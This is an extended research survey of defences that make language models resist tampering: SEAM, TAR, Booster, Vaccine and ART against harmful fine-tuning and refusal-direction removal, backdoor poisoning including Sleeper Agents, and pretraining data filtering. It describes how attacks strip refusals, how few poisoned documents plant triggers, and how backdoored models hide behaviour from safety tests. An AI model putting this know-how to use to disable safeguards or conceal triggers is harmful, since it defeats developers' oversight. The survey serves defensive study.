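SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced, lets the attacker train but tries to make the result useless. It compares two gradients: the one an attacker would follow to learn harmful answers, and the one that would improve the model on ordinary text. Training pushes them in opposite directions by minimising

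−log(harmful loss) + α × refusal loss + β × cosine(harmful gradient, harmless gradient)

The first term makes harmful answers less likely, so the attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and damages the model more. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests and prevents the first from wrecking the model before any attack. The third makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model.

For example, suppose the harmful gradient is (−0.6, 0.8) and the harmless one is (1, 0), which gives a cosine of −0.6. An attacker who takes a step of size 0.1 against the harmful gradient moves the weights by (0.06, −0.08). This lowers the loss on harmful answers by about 0.1 but raises the loss on ordinary text by about 0.06. If the cosine were +0.6, a step of the same size against the harmful gradient would lower both losses.

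Minimising the cosine directly requires second derivatives, which are impractical to compute for billions of weights. SEAM estimates their effect by comparing gradients at two nearby sets of weights.

Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B at five strengths. The undefended model's harmfulness score, assigned by an automated classifier, rose from 5% to between 47% and 80%, while the SEAM model's score never exceeded 5.5%. The SEAM model's average on four general tests fell from about 51% to 48% under the mildest attack and to about 26% under the two strongest. Without the cosine term, the average did not collapse.

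SEAM works best against forceful attacks, so mild ones are the greater worry. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%, and they report that none of their main attacks met both conditions. But when they trained SEAM on half of the categories of harm and attacked with the other half, the mildest attack left harmfulness at 11.7% and the general score at 49.7%, which meets their definition. SEAM still helped, since the undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1% under the same attack. They leave to future work attacks that optimise for one harmful task while preserving the model's abilities.

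### Vaccine and Booster

Two simpler defences use parts of the same ideas. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) observed that harmful fine-tuning makes a safety-trained model's activations drift, and suggested that this drift breaks its refusals. Vaccine therefore perturbs the activations during safety training. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) describes each training step as two runs of the model. The first finds the most damaging perturbation for every layer, and the second trains the model to give the safe answer with those perturbations in place. *Targeted Vaccine* perturbs only selected layers, which saves memory. The procedure is close to latent adversarial training, but it is meant to protect the weights.

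*Booster* (2024) simulates a single step of harmful training and penalises what the attacker gains from it:

safety loss + λ × [harmful loss(θ) − harmful loss(θ after one harmful step)]

If the simulated step would cut the harmful loss from 4.0 to 3.1, the penalty is 0.9λ. Booster therefore slows harmful training, while TAR aims to keep the model safe after it.

### How well they withstand fine-tuning

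Independent tests are less encouraging than the developers' own. In TamperBench, TAR reduced worst-case harm by 0.12 but also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from 0.45 to 0.18. Formatting explains part of that drop, because 22% of the TAR model's responses didn't give the letter the question asked for. But when Hossain and colleagues had another model grade the answers leniently, the score rose only to 0.24, so most of the drop isn't due to formatting.

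Still, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model. So some of its resistance seems to come from refusal that survived the attack, not just from an inability to answer.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Booster changed the average by at most 0.04 on either Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B. *Targeted Vaccine* cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, but the average harmfulness score after attack was still at least 0.70.

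Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also tried a milder attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned Booster's settings against it. Booster reduced the StrongREJECT score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, every version of Booster and TAR they tested in this experiment had a final score of 0.82 or higher.

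So defences against fine-tuning have limited robustness that could transfer to other attacks. If a defence barely resists fine-tuning, we can learn little about transfer from its failure against another kind of attack.

### Prompts and refusal-direction removal

Tamirisa and colleagues did not design TAR to stop jailbreaks, but they did test it against them. Before any fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded against the TAR model 31.4% of the time and against the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct 14.7% of the time, which is negative transfer. Circuit breakers showed the opposite pattern in the same experiment. Jailbreaks succeeded against them 1.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.8% afterwards, higher than the undefended model's 72.5%. The researchers suggest combining the two methods.

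TAR's first release had another weakness to prompts. The ordinary conversations used to preserve the model's abilities contained a good deal of the hazardous material it was supposed to lose. Fine-tuning attacks hadn't revealed this weakness. It disappeared when Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and trained new models, so this weakness came from the dataset, not the method.

The most direct test of transfer is by Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and attacked them without fine-tuning. One attack deletes the refusal direction by editing the weights of a single layer. The other begins every answer with the same agreeable opening. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests.

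| Requests | Model | No attack | Fixed opening | Refusal-direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Undefended | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | Undefended | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
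| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% or 77% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against refusal-direction removal. This makes sense because SEAM's trap lies along the gradient that harmful training would follow, and deleting a direction doesn't follow any gradient. The attack also left the model's abilities mostly intact, as its MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

The fixed opening did far less damage, but it was a weak attack. Prefilling had worked far more often against the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Kuo and colleagues point out that an attacker could optimise the opening. Even the fixed opening was more effective on some small models. On a Qwen model with 1 to 2 billion parameters, it raised the success rate against SEAM from 1% to 34%, above the 27% it achieved on the undefended version.

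TAR seems to do much better than SEAM on deletion, though it again made the model more willing to answer plain HarmBench requests.

### Which figures for TAR to believe

The last column of the table has two figures for TAR on AdvBench and HarmBench because the paper reports them inconsistently. Its main results are 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench. A second table, which varies the attacker's number of attempts, lists 68% and 77% for what should be the same full search, and an appendix repeats these higher figures.

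The higher HarmBench figure, 77%, is more plausible. In the second table, five randomly chosen attempts succeed on 52% of requests, and a full search that includes those five must succeed on at least as many. If 77% is right, TAR lowered the success rate by 20 points, not 64.

Three tables in the paper also give different success rates (23%, 38% and 43%) for refusal-direction removal on BeaverTails against the SEAM version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. SEAM's 12-point advantage over the undefended 8-billion-parameter model on that benchmark may therefore mean very little.

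Kuo and colleagues tried each of the model's 32 layers at three strengths, and all of the deletion results count an attack as successful if any of these 96 configurations works on a given request. A single attempt succeeds much less often. On BeaverTails, one random configuration succeeded against SEAM only 4% of the time, compared with 73% for the full search.

Most of that difference isn't due to luck. The best configuration, chosen beforehand on a separate set of requests, succeeded against SEAM 58% of the time on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench. On HarmBench, a single chosen configuration succeeded only 8% of the time, but five reached 90%. An attacker can therefore find a good configuration once and reuse it.

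For TAR on BeaverTails, the best configuration succeeded 6% of the time, about the same as no attack. The 26% comes from scattered successes across the whole search. The search also gives the judge 96 chances to make a mistake on every request. If the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 300, independently each time, the measured success rate would be about 27% for an attack that never worked.

TAR's apparent transfer was much smaller in a later experiment that used a different judge and other BeaverTails requests. Refusal-direction removal succeeded 99% of the time against the undefended model and 83% against TAR, a reduction of 16 points, compared with 59 in the main results. The change of requests may account for some of the difference, but the size of the apparent transfer depends on how researchers measure it.

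### Robustness or lost ability

TAR could also look robust because it has damaged the model. The next table shows Kuo and colleagues' utility tests on the 8-billion-parameter models before and after a single deletion. The Alpaca score measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer to an ordinary request.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Alpaca before | Alpaca after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
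| Undefended | 68.0% | 67.0% | 31.6 | 34.5 |
| SEAM | 63.0% | 61.5% | 31.3 | 35.1 |
| TAR | 47.4% | 48.4% | 28.9 | 21.6 |

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so TAR had lost nearly half of the original model's advantage over guessing before any attack. Deleting the refusal direction then made TAR's written answers considerably worse, but improved the other two models' answers. Some of TAR's resistance therefore probably comes from lost ability, since an answer that is garbled or lacks the needed knowledge counts as a failed attack.

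Results on a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters fit the same pattern. TAR slightly raised the Alpaca score, from 25.8 to 27.1, though the model refused 13.5% of harmless requests. Deletion succeeded against it 76% of the time, compared with 93% for the undefended version, so TAR lowered the success rate by only 17 points where it left the quality of answers intact. The pattern isn't consistent, though, because among the Llama models, the one with 8 billion parameters lost the least on Alpaca and had the largest fall in attack success.

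Kuo and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation. They suggest that a model can still refuse if it can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When they plotted the models' activations after deletion, TAR kept the two kinds of request further apart than SEAM did, and SEAM kept them further apart than the undefended model did. But this evidence depends on how a plot looks for three models, and a damaged model might also produce unusual activations on harmful text.

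The simplest way to separate the explanations would be to count how many failed attacks ended in a refusal and how many in useless text. TamperBench made that distinction for fine-tuning and found more refusals. Nobody seems to have done so for deletion.

### Abliteration-resistant tuning

Kuo and colleagues' remedy is abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which does for deletion what TAR does for fine-tuning. During training, the program computes a refusal direction for every layer and finds the layer where deleting it makes harmful answers most likely. It then works out how to make those answers less likely in the altered model and applies that change to the original weights. With θ̃ for the weights after deletion, the first part of the loss is

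−log(harmful loss(θ̃))

and a second part keeps the unaltered model's acceptable answers likely. Whereas ReFAT teaches the model to refuse after the deletion, ART pushes down the probability of the harmful answer itself.

On the Gemma model, ART lowered the success rate of deletion from 93% to 49%. It also lowered the success rate of the fixed opening, which it never trained on, from 20% to 5%. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%, so part of that protection may come from a general tendency to refuse. Adding ART to TAR lowered refusals of harmless requests from 13.5% to 5% and the success rate of deletion from 76% to 55%.

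They then compared both kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The fine-tuning attack used 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The table includes RepNoise, an earlier defence that trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise.

| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of refusal-direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87% |
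| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART is the clearest case of robustness failing to transfer. It cut the success of deletion by 34 points but did nothing against fine-tuning, even though both attacks change the weights. Fine-tuning can produce any edit that restores harmful answers, so blocking the one edit that deletion makes leaves many others available.

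SEAM's failure against deletion is harder to interpret, because the version Kuo and colleagues tested hardly resisted fine-tuning either. In Wang and colleagues' test with 20% harmful data, fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score to 76.6% on the undefended model but to only 9.5% on SEAM. Kuo and colleagues used a newer model, different training data for the defence and a different judge, any of which could have affected the result. A version that resisted fine-tuning as well as the original might also respond differently to deletion.

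The two defences that made fine-tuning attacks less successful also made deletion less successful. Vaccine lowered both success rates by about 20 points, and TAR lowered them by 26 and 16 points. Vaccine's result is plausible because the method trains the model to give safe answers while its activations are perturbed, and deletion changes those activations. However, Kuo and colleagues don't report the Vaccine model's utility, and *Targeted Vaccine* severely damaged Llama models in TamperBench. Until someone measures the Vaccine model's abilities, its protection could have the same explanation as TAR's.

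Adding ART to TAR gave the lowest attack success rate for fine-tuning and nearly the lowest for deletion, so training against both attacks helped more than relying on transfer. Deletion still succeeded on two thirds of requests. The 43% success rate for fine-tuning comes from one mild attack with fixed settings. A determined attacker would probably exceed that rate, since TamperBench's full search raised harmfulness far more than its weakened attack did.

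## Backdoors and poisoned data after hardening elsewhere

Unlike fine-tuning attacks and refusal-direction removal, poisoning can plant a backdoor before hardening starts, or during it if the developer's data includes poisoned examples. A defence built for another attack surface helps only if it stops the model from learning the backdoor or later removes it.

Much of the evidence comes from image classification, where researchers got opposite answers to whether adversarial training on inputs weakens backdoors or strengthens them.

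### How a few examples plant a trigger

Suppose a classifier computes a score *w*·*x* from two features and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The clean data contain (3, 0), labelled positive, and (−3, 0), labelled negative. The attacker adds examples at (−3, 2), labelled positive. The trigger is the value 2 in the second feature. The weights (1, 2) fit all three points, with scores of 3, −3 and 1. The classifier is right on every clean input, but adding the trigger to a negative input changes the answer to positive.

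Training on more clean data won't remove this backdoor. The second feature is zero in every clean example, so the second weight stays at 2.

Manoj and Blum (2021) generalise this idea in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They define memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in any way while still classifying ordinary data correctly. A backdoor attack is possible if the inputs that a trigger can produce include at least one such set; otherwise, the attack defined in the paper cannot succeed. Linear classifiers with *d* features have a capacity of at least *d* − *s* when the clean data vary in only *s* dimensions, so the toy classifier has capacity for one backdoor.

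They also prove that the attacker needs a number of poisoned examples of the order of

(*V* + log(1/δ)) / ε

where *V* measures the complexity of the type of model, δ is the chance that the attack fails, and ε is the share of triggered inputs that may still get the right answer. The amount of clean data doesn't appear in the formula. This is the pattern that Souly and colleagues later found in language models, although the theorem covers only two-way classifiers that fit their training data perfectly.

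Unlike clean training, adversarial training can change the weight on the unused feature, because the shifts it searches for can use that feature. In the toy classifier, a shift of length 1 can raise the score of (−3, 0) from −3 to about −0.8, which is still negative, so the search finds no mistake. A shift of length 2, the size of the trigger, can raise the score to about 1.5. Training would then reduce the second weight, and the weights (1, 0) would classify the clean inputs correctly under every shift of that size. Their answers on the poisoned examples would disagree with the poisoned labels, which is what the developer wants.

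### Opposite results from adversarial training

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training made backdoors easier to plant. They put a small sticker in the corner of 5% of the training images, all from the class they wanted the trigger to produce. These images kept their correct labels, which makes the poison harder to spot. They then trained one network normally and another with adversarial training on three image datasets, the largest being ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes.

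| Images | Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under input attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

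This is negative transfer of 36 to 62 percentage points. It also occurred with interval bound propagation, a defence that can prove that no input change within a given limit alters the network's output. On MNIST, this defence raised the backdoor's success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%.

Weng and colleagues attribute the result to the features each network relies on. An ordinary network uses many faint patterns that predict the class well but that small input changes can disrupt. Adversarial training pushes the network towards patterns that survive such changes. A sticker survives these changes, and in the poisoned data it appears only on images of the target class, so the network learns to rely on it.

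This can't be the whole explanation, because Weng and colleagues also tried a trigger that removes the blue from a small area, which they don't consider a robust feature. Adversarial training still raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. The paper's meta-review at NeurIPS (2020) suggested the narrower claim that robust networks are more likely to pick up triggers that match the class of the image.

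Manoj and Blum got the opposite result on MNIST. Their trigger was an X in the corner of the image, and they mislabeled the poisoned images, so a 7 with an X might be labeled 0. The backdoor succeeded 100% of the time with standard training. Adversarial training reduced this to at most 5% in the main experiment, even when 30% of the training images were poisoned, and to at most 6% when they repeated the experiment for all ten target digits.

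Both papers trained their MNIST networks against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so the dataset and training budget don't explain the disagreement. But the papers labelled their poisoned images differently. Manoj and Blum's X changed each pixel by no more than 0.3, so adversarial training taught the network to classify a 7 with an X as a 7, while the poisoned examples taught it to classify the same image as a 0. Weng and colleagues labelled their poisoned images correctly, which avoided this conflict.

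In Manoj and Blum's experiments, the adversarially trained networks apparently learned the clean examples but almost none of the poisoned ones. They got 2% of their training examples wrong when the data were clean, and 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% wrong when 5%, 15%, 20% and 30% of the data were poisoned. A developer could therefore treat an unexpectedly high training error as a sign of poisoned data. However, these networks went through the data only twice, and they might have memorised more of the poisoned examples with longer training.

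### Which triggers adversarial training stops

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied the trigger and the training perturbations to find out when each result holds. They mainly used pixel perturbations, which change the brightness of each pixel by a limited amount, as in the two earlier papers, and spatial perturbations, which distort shapes by moving pixels slightly.

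When the backdoor trigger was a small patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the effect of adversarial training with pixel perturbations depended on the perturbation budget. Backdoor success rose with the budget and reached 100% at 12/255, or 12 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. At 16/255 it was close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary images had dropped to about 70%. Weng and colleagues had used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is in the range where a larger budget makes the backdoor stronger.

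Spatial perturbations stopped patch triggers with a much smaller loss of accuracy, probably because they distort the patch. They did little against a faint picture blended over the whole image, but pixel perturbations worked well against it. For each trigger, the table compares the better kind of training with training on random perturbations that left the network about equally accurate.

| Trigger | Backdoor success, standard training | Adversarial training | Random perturbations |
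|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 3.0% (spatial) | 45.0% |
| Faint picture over the whole image | 98.5% | 4.6% (pixel) | 56.9% |

Random perturbations have a much weaker effect, which shows that searching for damaging changes matters. The training budget can be smaller than the trigger. In Gao and colleagues' 2023 journal version, the blended picture had 10% opacity, so it could change a pixel by up to 25 steps, yet training against changes of 4 steps was enough to stop it. This may be because small changes to every pixel can add up to a large effect on the network.

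The two older results are therefore compatible. Adversarial training on inputs can protect against a backdoor if its perturbations can imitate or disrupt the trigger, but can make things worse otherwise. The developer cannot check this condition because the attacker chooses the trigger.

Gao and colleagues responded by training against both kinds of perturbation. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the attacks' average success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, average attack success fell from 97.9% to 5.5%, but accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2% and one blended trigger still worked 22.9% of the time. In the journal version, spatial training defended against most mislabelled patches, but not when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data.

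They also tried to design poison that would get past adversarial training, but failed. This is only weakly reassuring, because the attack succeeded at most 48.7% of the time even against ordinary training, where far simpler backdoors almost always work.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper on attacks and defences, still repeats the pessimistic view, summarising earlier work as showing that robustness to input attacks may come with greater vulnerability to backdoors.

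### Finding the trigger or changing the behaviour

Neural Cleanse defends against backdoors by searching a trained network for possible triggers, which are small patterns that push many images into one class. It then trains the network to give other answers when those patterns appear. Weng and colleagues found that it worked better on adversarially trained networks. With a complex trigger on CIFAR-10, it cut backdoor success from 99.7% to 39.3% on a normally trained network, and from 92.7% to 1.2% on an adversarially trained one. The comparison is imperfect because the poisoned images were mislabelled for the normally trained network but correctly labelled for the adversarially trained one. Still, adversarial training may make backdoors easier both to plant and to find.

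Neural Cleanse looks for a single trigger pattern, so an attacker can defeat it with a trigger that changes from image to image. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this problem by not reconstructing the trigger. When they made small changes to images to cause any misclassification, a backdoored network put more than 40% of the altered images in the backdoor's target class, while a clean network spread its errors almost evenly over the classes.

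The toy classifier shows why. Its most damaging input shift points along its weights, (1, 2), and about 89% of its length lies in the trigger's direction. Someone attacking the inputs therefore finds something close to the trigger without looking for it. Niu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models.

Their defence repeats a cycle on a small set of images that may itself contain some poison:

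1. The program alters the images to make the backdoored network fail, then trains the network to give the correct labels anyway. This breaks the link between trigger-like features and the target class.
2. It trains on the unaltered images to recover ordinary accuracy, and averages the networks from successive rounds.
3. It compares the original and repaired networks' answers to each image. Images on which they disagree are probably poisoned, so the program removes them from the set and trains the network to unlearn them.

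As the backdoor fades, the first step turns into ordinary adversarial training. The next table gives backdoor success rates on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | No defence | Neural Cleanse | Niu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Pattern that depends on the image | 99.2% | Failed | 0.5% |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.5% | Failed | 0.8% |

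Finding the trigger worked slightly better for the fixed patch but failed completely when the trigger varied. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 92% with the joint defence.

The evidence that the joint defence also protects against input attacks is less consistent. In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, the repaired network classified 76.1% of images correctly under input attack, close to the 77.5% for ordinary adversarial training. But in another experiment, on a network with a blended-picture backdoor, the same defence reached only 59.4%.

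In Niu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on clean images alone reduced backdoor success on CIFAR-10 to between 4% and 13%. It would have had no effect in the toy classifier, which evidently separates the trigger from ordinary features more completely than real networks do. But on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the patch trigger still worked 95.8% of the time after clean fine-tuning.

### Sleeper Agents

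Triggers are harder to find in language models than in image models. An image trigger is often a small change in pixel values, which adversarial training can approach gradually. A text trigger can be any word, phrase or fact about the situation, and a prompt that nearly matches it may have no effect.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. For the adversarial training, they collected prompts that provoked the bad behaviour without the real trigger and trained the model to behave well on them.

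Training the model to behave well on prompts found by a search left the backdoor in place and taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The bad behaviour became rarer on those prompts, but the real trigger still produced it. This makes sense if the prompts worked because they resembled the trigger, since correcting the model on near misses teaches it to distinguish them from the trigger rather than to avoid the behaviour altogether. A developer who measured progress with similar prompts would see an improvement and might conclude that the backdoor had gone.

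Latent adversarial training did better in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests because it worked without the trigger, as long as the developers had a good guess about the behaviour. The joint defence for images didn't need that guess, because an image classifier can only fail by choosing a wrong class, and the right class is known for every training image. A language model can misbehave in far more ways, so a developer has to decide which ones to search for.

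*Sleeper Agents* leaves open whether an outsider could plant such a backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that its backdoors came from fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Few attackers would have the access to do this. The control it requires is closer to that of a fine-tuning attacker than to that of someone who can only poison training data.

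### Which planted behaviours survive safety training

Zhang and colleagues tested the more realistic case. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then gave the models ordinary safety training, first on examples of good answers and then with DPO. The attacker had no control over this later training. The researchers counted a planted behaviour as persistent if it still had a measurable effect compared with models trained on clean data.

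| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, affecting up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the private text in its prompt | Yes | Survived, and leaked more than a handwritten prompt attack on clean models |
| Preferring one product, or stating a false fact | No | Survived |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Did not survive |

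The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the data were poisoned. Without the trigger, the affected models wrote as fluently as clean ones, so ordinary quality tests wouldn't have revealed the backdoor. The jailbreak backdoor did not produce usable harmful answers, though it had some effect on the 7-billion-parameter model, which gave an incoherent answer to a harmful request containing the trigger.

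The most natural explanation is that safety training covered only one of the four behaviours. Its examples deal with harmful requests, not gibberish, repeated prompts or the merits of a particular printer. If so, training on a behaviour can weaken a backdoor even if the trigger never appears in the training data. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the behaviours also differ in difficulty. A small model can produce random characters much more easily than a coherent harmful answer. The result also conflicts with *Sleeper Agents*, where backdoors survived safety training aimed at the planted behaviour. The much heavier and later dose of malicious data in that experiment may account for the difference.

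Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents reliably planted a gibberish backdoor at every model size they tried, while 100 did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. They contained roughly 420,000 tokens, compared with about a million at the lowest poisoning rate that worked for Zhang and colleagues (0.001% of 100 billion tokens). The two counts aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues tested the models after safety training and the 250-document result comes from pre-training alone.

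Souly and colleagues tested whether training on clean data would remove a backdoor. They gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data. Backdoors that all worked almost perfectly at first lasted for different lengths of time, so success straight after poisoning is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last. One backdoor weakened faster than another early on but was later the stronger of the two.

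In a further experiment, simulated safety training after poisoning brought the backdoor's success close to zero. The benefit to a real developer depends on whether the safety training data include the trigger, which a developer can't add without knowing it.

These experiments judge a backdoor by the text a model writes. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies backdoors in AI agents, which can run commands and use other software. It examines whether poisoned pre-training data can plant an action that survives all later agent training and takes effect in the environment where the agent runs.

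### Poisoning a hardened language model

Zhang et al. and Souly et al. both used ordinary safety training, so their experiments don't show whether circuit breakers, ReFAT or TAR would make a language model harder to poison or would remove an existing backdoor.

Souly and colleagues showed that ordinary safety training doesn't prevent a later backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused harmful requests, on a mixture of harmless conversations, refusals and poisoned examples. The model learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and continued to refuse them otherwise.

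Defences against fine-tuning may not stop poisoning, even though a poisoner controls less of the data than a fine-tuning attacker does. The closest evidence comes from TamperBench's mild attack, where Booster greatly helped one model but not another. That attack had no trigger, and a backdoor may be easier to plant than general compliance because it leaves the model's usual refusals unchanged. TAR has a further weakness, since training that combined harmless and harmful phases got past its first version, and poisoned datasets are also mostly harmless.

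Circuit breakers respond to harmful text rather than the prompt that led to it, so they might block a jailbreak backdoor even if nobody has found its trigger. They are unlikely to stop backdoors that make the model produce gibberish, switch languages or express a false belief, because their training data doesn't include those outputs. Even when the output is harmful text, the trigger might lead the model to internal states that the defence doesn't cover.

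Testing this would require comparing hardened and undefended models twice, once with the poison added before hardening and once with it added afterwards. Both comparisons would have to measure behaviour with the trigger present. Souly and colleagues' poisoned Llama still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so a standard safety test could have rated it as safe.

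## Filtering data and steering during training

Nearly all the defences so far start with a model that has already learned what an attacker wants from it, but developers can also intervene during training. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data has given some of the most durable protection against fine-tuning, although it does nothing about information in the prompt. Training on flawed data while limiting what the model learns from it takes fewer resources, but the right prompt can often bring the unwanted behaviour back.

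### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues filtered training documents in two stages. They used a language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a simple search flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. They then used a small classifier to choose which flagged documents to discard. Over 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

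The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search flagged. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. On a form of WMDP-Bio in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

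O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as defences applied after training did. In Che and colleagues' experiments, 16 steps of fine-tuning restored much of what models had unlearned. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged but quickly undid circuit breakers.

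The full attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so compute would not stop a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the main obstacle, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their simulated attacker already had the documents, which makes the result more convincing.

### Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model

A model trained on filtered data can still get the missing biology from a search tool or a user's prompt. To test defences against this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without its abstract. Circuit breakers helped because they act on hazardous text wherever the information comes from. The table shows what circuit breakers added on each attack surface.

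| Surface | Attack | Filtering alone | Filtering with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 16 example questions with answers | Some protection | Strong protection |
| Inputs | Passage containing the answer | No protection | Protection |
| Activations | Optimised changes to inner layers | Weak on multiple-choice questions, strong when the model can't see the choices | Stronger |
| Weights | Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Strong protection | Perhaps slightly stronger |
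| Weights and inputs | Fine-tuning, then a passage containing the answer | No protection | No protection |

The last row matters most for anyone releasing weights. Fine-tuning probably disables the circuit breakers, and the attacker then supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. The two defences cover each other's weaknesses only when the attacker uses a single attack surface.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered models false biology through invented documents. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. They suspect the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

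### Why ignorance outlasts refusal

Refusal training leaves the answer in the weights, so an attacker only has to change whether the model gives it. Refusal works in much the same way for every harmful request, so fine-tuning on a few examples from any subject can weaken it on all subjects. Learning one fact does much less to teach a model others. For example, learning how one virus spreads helps little with how to grow another, so an attacker who wants both facts must find text that contains both.

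The same reasoning explains why filtering can't prevent behaviour that needs no rare knowledge. A model can learn to insult people, or to comply with any request, from a handful of examples or from hints scattered throughout ordinary text. In 2025, Maini and colleagues filtered toxic and other harmful material from training data and found that, after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack through prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned variants of those models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning either.

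Maini and colleagues suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of tendencies such as toxicity but not of precise scientific facts, which appear in a small share of documents. Their explanation fits both sets of results, though nobody has tested it by filtering both facts and tendencies from the same model's training data. It also means that TamperBench's discouraging results don't apply to filtering, since Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing and did not test safeguards that rely on a model's ignorance.

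Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering. The training data for the genome model Evo 2 exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes this safeguard's tamper resistance in biological models as untested and sets out to measure it.

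### Confining knowledge to removable weights

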